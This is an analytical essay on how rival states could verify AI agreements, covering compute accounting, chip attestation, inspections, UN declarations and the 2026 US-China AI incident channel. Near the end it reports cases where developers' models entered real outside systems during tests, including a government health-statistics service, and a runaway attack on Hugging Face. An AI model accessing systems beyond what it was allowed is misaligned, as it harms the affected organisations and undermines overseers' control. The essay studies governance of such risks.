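Monitors need the operator's records to learn what the chips at a known site are doing. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise anything.

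Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method called compute accounting. The operator lists what its chips did, and the monitors verify as much of the list as they can. The monitors then assess whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run.

At 40 percent use, a chip with the speed assumed above performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If monitors can verify 80 percent of that time, the 43 million unverified chip-hours are too few for such a run, even at 60 percent use, when it would take 46 million. But two such data centres would have 86 million unverified chip-hours, which is enough. At a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a run takes only 7 million chip-hours at 40 percent use, so monitors would have to verify about 97 percent of the chip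 time at a single site to rule one out.

Monitors could verify an entry on the list by rerunning part of the work and comparing the results. Chips round numbers slightly differently under different conditions, so the results might not match even if the entry is accurate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict these rounding differences and reproduce the results exactly. This method applies to inference, the use of a finished model, but not yet to training.

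No laboratory would hand its training data and model to a rival for this purpose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. While the chips run, the data centre would publish cryptographic commitments, which are short codes computed from the data. The codes don't reveal the data, but they no longer match if anyone changes it. The operator would later send the actual data to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both countries, though nobody has built one yet. Computers there would check that the data match the codes and that the work followed the rules, and would release only the verdict.

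### Chips and devices that attest to their use

A chip could report on its own work. The H100 already checks its basic software when it starts, and it can sign a statement about its state with a factory-installed key. It also has counters for the operations it performs. But these counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined government. Ansari also notes that the H100's protected mode does not yet work across many chips at once, which a frontier training run would require.

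One of the stronger proposed designs places a small second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that destroys secret keys if someone opens it. The second processor would monitor all data going in and out of the chip, count the chip's operations and produce records that the owner cannot forge. Its designers are confident that some version would work but expect early versions to be less secure.

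Each country would also have to trust chips that the other had designed or made. Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a hidden function might go undetected. They expect faster progress from separate devices, such as monitors on the network cables between chips. These devices can use simpler, older chips, which the two countries could inspect or even manufacture together.

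Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine these methods with others that rely on people. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

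In their view, each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat. One advantage of the devices and sensors is that engineers could add them to existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) recommends focusing on equipment that rivals could fit quickly to existing sites.

### Inspectors

Inspection is the only close check that needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count chips and install cameras to detect any removals. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 5 percent of them, inspectors who look for 100 chips chosen at random have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If only 1 percent are gone, the chance falls to 63 percent, and inspectors would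 need to look for about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Whether 1,000 missing chips matter depends on the threshold, because they would take eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 29 days to perform 10²⁴.

The visits must be a surprise, or the operator could bring the chips back in time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this objection to the US bill. The version a House committee passed in March allows merely "periodic" audits.

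Inspectors at declared sites also learn nothing about undeclared ones. Baker recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, concentrated on declared facilities for decades and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments gave the agency much stronger powers. For AI, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to help find secret sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

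### A monitoring network and automatic inspections

Daley's joint secretariat would be unusual for an agreement between two countries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, analyzes 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. These figures reflect what governments have preferred and don't measure which methods worked best.

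The Uppsala proposal would create a multilateral AI treaty with its own organisation. A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites and would inspect other sites when a member asked or the data looked unusual. Data from the test-ban organisation's network can similarly prompt a request for an on-site inspection once that treaty is in force.

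The main difference from nuclear practice is that an anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments rarely use their right to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector, so inspections should not depend on someone being willing to make an accusation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests similar triggers, including computing that does not fit the declared work, credible reports from outsiders and failure to file a required report.

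If suspicious readings automatically trigger inspections, the political dispute shifts to how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose the network checks 1,000 large data centres once a month and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that are following the rules. It would order about 50 needless inspections a month, or 600 a year. That many is not impossible, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. But if only one site a year broke the rules, inspectors would make about 600 fruitless visits for each one that found a violation, and the operators would soon complain. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. The Geneva experts faced the same trade-off in 1958, when earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union objected to automatic inspections because it saw them as a chance to spy.

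The inspectors would also have a harder task than those who look for chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. Experts who can tell the difference are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

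### How long preparation would take

Studies of verification broadly agree that rivals could monitor large training runs after a few years of work, but disagree about how much they could monitor before then.

| Study | Possible soon | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | An incomplete first system that governments can expand | Secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets |
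| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and a chip registry | Secure reporting by chips, at least two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on computing in data centres, verifiable after about five years of serious effort |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, devices and sensors that a state cannot circumvent |
| Ansari | Inspections and coarse monitoring of power | Chips that count operations, 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more to spread |

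Scher and Thiergart seem more hopeful than Harack and colleagues, who consider rules on computing in data centres unverifiable today, mainly because the two groups want to verify different things. Inspectors could soon establish where most declared chips are, but proving what the chips compute without exposing secrets is much harder. Scher and Thiergart argue that more intrusive access can often replace missing technology if governments want an agreement badly enough. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armed forces use the same data centres for secret work. They think separate monitoring devices might take only months to design and build, although installing them everywhere would take longer.

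Baker concludes from the nuclear record that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those arms control has already overcome. Almost every country has accepted an obligation to disclose its civilian nuclear sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The strongest verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two countries inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. But Baker thinks governments are less willing to pay for verification of AI, because they give its dangers a lower priority.

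All these estimates assume that governments start work. The Group of Scientific Experts needed two decades to develop the test-ban network, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to take that long again. He suggests short rounds of joint testing by laboratories, chip makers and government agencies before negotiations begin. The tests should measure what each method detects, how quickly, and what secrets it reveals, since fear of spying could otherwise stop an agreement.

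A run on 100,000 chips crosses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so the secretariat might not receive a monthly report until afterward. An AI agreement would need continuous reports and a short deadline for deciding on an inspection, similar to the 96 hours the council would have under the comprehensive test ban.

### Compute as a warning sign

Even perfect monitoring of compute would not measure what an AI model can do, because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 10²⁶ in about 20 months, and its developer would no longer have to declare it.

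Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by training a small model on a larger one's answers or by giving an existing model more computing time for each question. Ansari describes both as gaps in rules that count only training compute. The second especially complicates monitoring, because a data centre that appears to be only serving customers may be making its model more capable.

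A fixed threshold therefore misses some powerful models and catches more and more ordinary ones. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of declarations but miss more of the powerful models trained with less compute. Lowering it would cover those models, but monitors would have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, enforcement would probably fail first in the search for hidden sites.

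Seismologists had a milder version of this problem when they estimated a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude. The formula differed between Nevada and Kazakhstan, but it stayed the same from year to year, and they could correct it using tests of known yield. A formula relating compute to ability would soon become inaccurate.

Daley replies that the agreement is meant to give warning, not to measure ability. A very large run still leaves evidence before the model is ready. If two countries have equally good algorithms, the one that trains with ten times as much compute will usually get a better model, so both governments have reason to watch the largest runs. Harack and colleagues add that chips will remain easier to control than data or algorithms, no matter how AI methods change.

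This reply is convincing for surprises that come from much larger training runs. Monitoring could show that a rival had begun a run several times larger than any before, weeks or months before the model was ready. It would give little warning of a breakthrough in algorithms that a laboratory tested on a few thousand chips. Daley accepts that training compute will not serve as a warning sign forever and that the two countries would have to change what they monitor as the technology develops. They could begin by also monitoring the compute that finished models use, but that would let each country observe far more of the other's ordinary business.

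## Shared principles for AI on the model of space law

Monitoring large AI training runs would take years of preparation, but governments can agree on principles much sooner. They did this for space, first in UN resolutions and then in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, before anyone had landed on the Moon. Since 2024 they have adopted several statements about AI, and the most specific one deals with human control over the use of nuclear weapons. None of these statements requires a government to report anything, and a rival would find it very hard to detect a breach.

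### Harding's argument

Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, presented the space treaty as a precedent for AI in *Lessons from history* (2020). The superpowers signed it in the middle of the Cold War, which was at least as dangerous a time as 2020. They limited the text to what both could accept and did not wait until they could predict how the technology would develop. When astronauts reached the Moon, governments already had a legal framework to build on. As with space technology in the 1960s, the advance in AI may be enormous, nobody knows when or how it will come, and the major powers distrust one another. Harding concludes that AI researchers are wrong to doubt that governments can agree even on general principles.

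Harding also credits political leadership, such as Kennedy's promise to put a man on the Moon, and thinks commentators focus too much on the United States and China. Britain, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan and African countries could also shape the rules for AI. The space treaty is a poor example of such broad influence, because the two superpowers wrote the main drafts.

Harding concedes that the treaty will probably not last as the framework for space. Its drafters did not foresee that launches would become so cheap or that private companies could afford them, and it does little about debris. The criticism about companies is too harsh, because Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

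A bigger problem is that one success, the Outer Space Treaty, shows only that hostile powers can agree. In the same decade, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to ban all nuclear tests. Each could detect the other's space launches, and US officials thought a few hidden bombs in orbit would not change the military balance. Harding does not examine whether similar conditions hold for AI.

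The timing also differs. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation points out in Quartz that algorithms are already everywhere and that businesses increasingly depend on them. In 1967, few companies had business in space to protect. Khan adds that any first set of rules will be partly wrong or soon out of date, so governments need a body that can revise it. The space treaty created no such body, and governments have never settled what its term "harmful interference" means.

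Quartz also contrasts the treaty's firm bans, such as the one on military bases on the Moon, with the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. One of these is that AI "should benefit people and the planet". A spacecraft could photograph a base on the Moon, but no photograph or measurement could show that a government had broken this principle.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

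In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. The statement rules out leaving that decision to a machine, but it does not cover the steps leading up to it. Suppose an AI system analyses radar data, reports incoming missiles and recommends one of three responses, and a president with five minutes to decide approves the recommendation. The statement permits this because a human made the decision, even if the president could do little except trust the system.

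A rival could hardly detect a breach, because the software would run inside guarded command centres and a government could hand over a decision to it without changing anything a satellite can photograph. The rival might learn of the handover from a spy, or only after a launch.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution, which demanded "human control and oversight" over the whole system for commanding and communicating with nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Experts fear that false or corrupted data could mislead an AI system and lead to a hasty launch, which the US-Chinese statement does nothing to prevent. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with this danger.

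The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The United States had affirmed a year earlier that humans should decide on nuclear war. A state could hold that view and still oppose the resolution, which covers much more than the final decision and links its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. But most of the governments whose conduct the resolution addresses have not accepted it.

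### What China and the United States reported in 2026

Xi met President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. China's account, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), attributes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control" to Xi. It reports Trump as saying only that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) also presents human control as Xi's view of what the two sides "should" maintain.

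China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went somewhat further afterwards, saying the two leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The White House announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that a few hours before the meeting Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". That week Trump also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

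Each government issued its own account, so the sentence on human control is a Chinese position, not a joint commitment, and neither government can hold the other to agreed wording. The sentence is also much vaguer than the 2024 statement. For example, if a person gives an AI system a task and lets it work alone for a day, governments could reasonably disagree about whether that system is under human control.

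### Declarations on military AI

In 2024 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 6 states abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the resolution named dangers including an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It encouraged states to address these dangers but did not ban anything.

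A similar resolution passed the full Assembly in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The US delegation said, in an explanation that Klare quotes, that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, although the resolution only arranged a meeting.

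Governments held that meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first under UN auspices on AI in the military domain. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the United States did not attend. Participants discussed measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on measures, but most thought further talks would be useful.

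The Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, comes closer to lawmaking. It calls on the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish the elements of a possible new agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". It passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Of the three largest military powers, the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained.

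Outside the United Nations, the United States launched a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023. It describes good practice, such as testing systems thoroughly and being able to switch them off. More than 50 countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The UN also runs a global dialogue on AI governance, and governments are now preparing for its second meeting.

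A panel of this kind could give rivals a shared set of facts, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for nuclear testing. But that group could use seismic records that countries shared, and countries do not exchange comparable records of their frontier AI development.

The most recent vote shows how quickly support can shrink. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the governance of non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Many governments that had not opposed the panel in February voted against this draft, although it was partly meant to support the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes largely procedural objections. The European Union thought the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia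 and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies.

The following table compares the main texts.

| Text | Who accepted it | What it rules out | Could a rival see a breach? | Must states report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese statement, 2024 | Both leaders | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | Hardly | No |
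| China's account of the summit, 2026 | China | AI outside human control, undefined | No | No |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | 118 states, against six nuclear-armed ones | Nuclear command systems without human oversight | Hardly | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 states, without the United States or Russia | Nothing | Nothing to breach | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 states, without the United States, Russia or China | Nothing yet | Nothing to breach | No |
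| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Nearly all voting states, without the United States | Nothing | Nothing to breach | No |

### The 2024 statement and the space treaty, clause by clause

The 2024 US-Chinese statement is the best candidate for comparison with the Outer Space Treaty, because the two leading AI powers both accepted it and it concerns a specific act.

| Article of the space treaty | What it requires | Counterpart in the 2024 statement |
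|---|---|---|
| IV | Place no nuclear weapons in orbit | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| VI | Take responsibility for companies and supervise them | None |
| IX | Consult others before an activity that might cause harmful interference | None |

In Article IV, states promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The 2024 statement is weaker because it only records that two leaders see a need for human control. It is also harder to interpret, since human control is a matter of degree, while a warhead is either in orbit or not. Even Article IV led to a dispute about what it covers, over the Soviet orbital missile, and two governments would find far more to dispute in the phrase "human control". Other countries can detect every launch into orbit, but they have no similar way to tell that a government has changed the software in its command centres.

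Governments already reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, so the lack of a clause like Article VI matters little for that decision. It would matter a great deal for Xi's broader principle, because private companies develop many of the most capable models. If a US company lost control of a model, China could not cite any promise by the US government to supervise the company.

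The statement also contains nothing like Article IX. A government that plans to use AI in its missile warning system does not have to tell its rival, although the dialogue agreed in September 2026 would give it a chance to. Copying the article's wording would not be enough, because each state would still judge for itself whether its plans might cause harm. A more useful rule would name the event that requires advance notice, such as an AI system taking over a task in nuclear warning or command from people.

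### How principles might become law

Space law began with non-binding statements like these, and within a few years much of their wording was in a binding treaty. EU Cyber Direct's *Could cyber diplomacy learn from outer space* describes the treaty as an upgrade from the non-binding texts before it. On this view, the 2024 statement could be a similar early step. It gives future negotiators some agreed wording, and a government that has repeated a principle for years may be embarrassed to reject it in a treaty.

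The politics of the 1960s were more favourable, however. Both superpowers wanted the 1963 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and the race to the Moon gave them a reason to finish a treaty soon. By contrast, the United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US government has thus said it will prevent the kind of development that supporters of soft principles hope for.

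This could change, as the US position on a space treaty did between 1963 and 1966, but governments would need a reason to change their minds. EU Cyber Direct found that states in the UN talks on cyberspace took the subject seriously but did not feel enough urgency to compromise, whereas the space powers had "looked over the edge of the abyss". The use of AI in nuclear command probably comes closest to creating that kind of urgency, since Washington and Beijing both fear it.

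Nonbinding rules do not always become binding law, even in space. Sandler finds broad agreement on removing debris and preventing satellite collisions, but no workable way at present to make even widely accepted norms binding. The quick progress of the 1960s may have been an exception.

### What a statement tells a rival

A promise can make a government more predictable only if governments that intend to break it are less likely to make it than those that intend to keep it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would keep a promise about AI. Beijing would certainly make the promise if it meant to keep it, but might still make it nine times out of ten if it meant to break it, because it would expect never to be caught. Hearing the promise should then raise Washington's estimate only from 50 percent to about 53 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)).

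Now suppose the promise came with visits or notices that would make cheating risky, so that a government planning to cheat would accept it only three times out of ten. Washington's estimate should then rise to about 77 percent. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state shows restraint only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, so the promise would change Washington's behaviour only if it came with visits or notices.

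Bare statements can still have some value. An officer who opposes handing a decision to a machine can cite a leader's public promise, and a refusal to repeat an earlier promise may be a warning. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control also requires little trust, because few leaders would want to give up that power, but for the same reason a rival learns little from the promise.

The two governments could make the 2024 statement more informative without revealing their command software. Each could publish a list of the tasks in nuclear warning and command that it will not give to AI, and announce any change to the list in advance. An honest list would give the rival government something definite to plan around. Lies would still be hard to expose, although a spy or defector could show that a particular entry was untrue.

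## The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. During an incident, a government may have only hours to decide whether a rival's AI system has malfunctioned or attacked. A quick message might help it decide, whereas a statement of principles would be little help. The two governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report or who would answer messages. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the same questions in three Cold War agreements.

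### The hotline, the navies and the missile launches

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the US and Soviet governments signed the hotline agreement, which created a telegraph link with a radio backup. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver any message promptly to its leader. Operators sent text, which is easier to translate exactly than speech, and tested the link every hour.

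The agreement left the leaders to decide when to write, so it did not define an emergency. The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked a US spy ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate, so Moscow did not have to guess their purpose.

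Leaders could also lie over the hotline. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. US and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulating attacks and announce dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead. After an incident the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and officers met every year to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two US warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had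 a right to be there.

The agreement on missile launches, also from 1988, is the most exact of the three. Each country must tell the other the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before launching a long-range missile from land or a submarine. The notices go through a special centre in each capital. The receiving country can check them because its own satellites and radars will detect the launch. In 2023 Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States but said it would keep sending these notices.

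A notice must also reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

### Why China often did not answer

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. In April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and for hours the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked for a call. China's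 defence ministry declined, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

The equipment for the crisis lines worked well enough, but a Chinese officer can say very little until the top leadership has settled on a position, which takes time in a crisis. Beijing also suspends military talks to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Many Chinese strategists suspect that crisis lines mainly make it safer for US ships and planes to operate close to China, which Beijing wants them to stop doing.

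This last objection is weaker for AI, because laboratories in either country could cause an incident. The other two apply fully. An official who receives an alert at night will still need permission to reply, and Beijing could suspend the channel during an unrelated dispute.

### What the two governments agreed in September

US Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials at the Beijing summit in May. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models.

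On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the US side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that run out of control. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* also quotes him as saying they had agreed on an emergency line. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks.

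Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at their White House summit four days later. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
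| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the two texts describe the same arrangement. Because it appears in both, the arrangement is firmer than the summit's sentence on human control, which appeared only in China's account. Neither text defines an incident.

China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments have not explained which channel an officer should use if a military AI system fails.

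The commerce ministry expects the follow-up work on AI to stay within the trade talks. This gives the channel senior sponsors who meet often, but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met again in November.

### Bessent's account and the November exchange

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. Either government could use the direct channel to alert the other to a serious incident.

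Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, drew on a conversation with someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. It proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how soon, and with what information. It also proposed that they agree on what happens if a government fails to report, which Bessent had not mentioned.

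It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as announced. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that "next exchange" meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on 19 November. There Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

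The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this rule, one covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other only a "major military operation". An AI system that aims a single air-defence missile would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second.

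In his reported remarks, Bessent mentioned neither a separate session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. A caption to a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri, published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The leaders' conversation may therefore have been the whole exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What is still unspecified

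The Cold War agreements answered most of the questions that the AI channel leaves open.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Launch notices, 1988 | AI channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | The leaders' judgment | Collisions and other incidents; planned dangerous activities | Every launch of a long-range missile | An "incident", undefined |
| Who sends and receives it | Heads of government | The two navies | A special centre in each capital | Not stated |
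| How fast | Prompt delivery | Usually 3 to 5 days ahead for planned activities | At least 24 hours ahead | "Swiftly", with no deadline |
| What follows | Nothing required | A yearly review | The receiver can watch the launch | Not stated |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* lists most of the same gaps. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or common understanding of how to respond. One could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

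The hotline worked without a defined trigger, but the leaders who used it already knew they were in a crisis. An AI incident may begin inside a company, and officials may learn of it only if the company tells them. In that case, someone at the company has to know what to report.

The two governments may also want to define an incident differently. Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a danger to the ruling party's security. Yuyuan Tantian mentions deepfakes that undermine social trust, which US officials would probably not want to report to Beijing.

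### What the channel would have carried in 2026

Several developers' models entered real outside systems in 2026 during tests or training. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases.

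After the New York talks, Bessent also raised the case of a runaway attack on Hugging Face, a US platform where developers share AI models and tools. He blamed OpenAI's management rather than its AI agents, and said that laboratories could slow down at any time.

Whether the United States would have reported these cases to China depends on how the two countries define the trigger for a report. The table applies three possible definitions to two of the cases. The first comes from the US proposal and the second from Yuyuan Tantian. The third is narrower and easier to apply.

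| Trigger | Australian health statistics | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to national security | Probably not | Possibly |
| A model out of control or escaped | Probably | Yes |
| Entry into the other country's systems | No | Only if the attack reached Chinese users' accounts |

Under the first trigger, the channel might have gone unused all year. Under the second, US officials would have had to send several messages about American companies, mostly about events with no known effect on China. In the Australian case, a channel between Washington and Beijing would also not have reached the government that most needed to know.

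The timing would have depended mainly on the developers. OpenAI would have had to notice that its model had entered the Australian service and then tell US officials, who would have had to decide whether the case was serious enough to pass on. If a company takes a month to discover an intrusion, the news will arrive at least a month late even if the government forwards it within an hour. A deadline for governments would therefore achieve little without one for companies.

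Anthropic published its cases, so Chinese officials could read about them without a channel. An alert would have helped them only if it had come earlier or contained more detail. But more detail may reveal what an unreleased model can do, or a weakness the affected organisation has not yet fixed.

The channel would be most useful in a case that has not yet been reported. Suppose a US company's model enters the network of a Chinese electricity supplier during a test. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from the United States and cannot tell whether it is a failed experiment or a military operation. A message naming the company, the network and the time of entry could keep Beijing from retaliating, but only if it arrived before Chinese leaders decided how to respond and they believed it.

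### Confidence without verification

Lonergan judges the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. By that standard, their lack of verification is not a failure. The hotline had no verification either, but Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was still worth sending over it.

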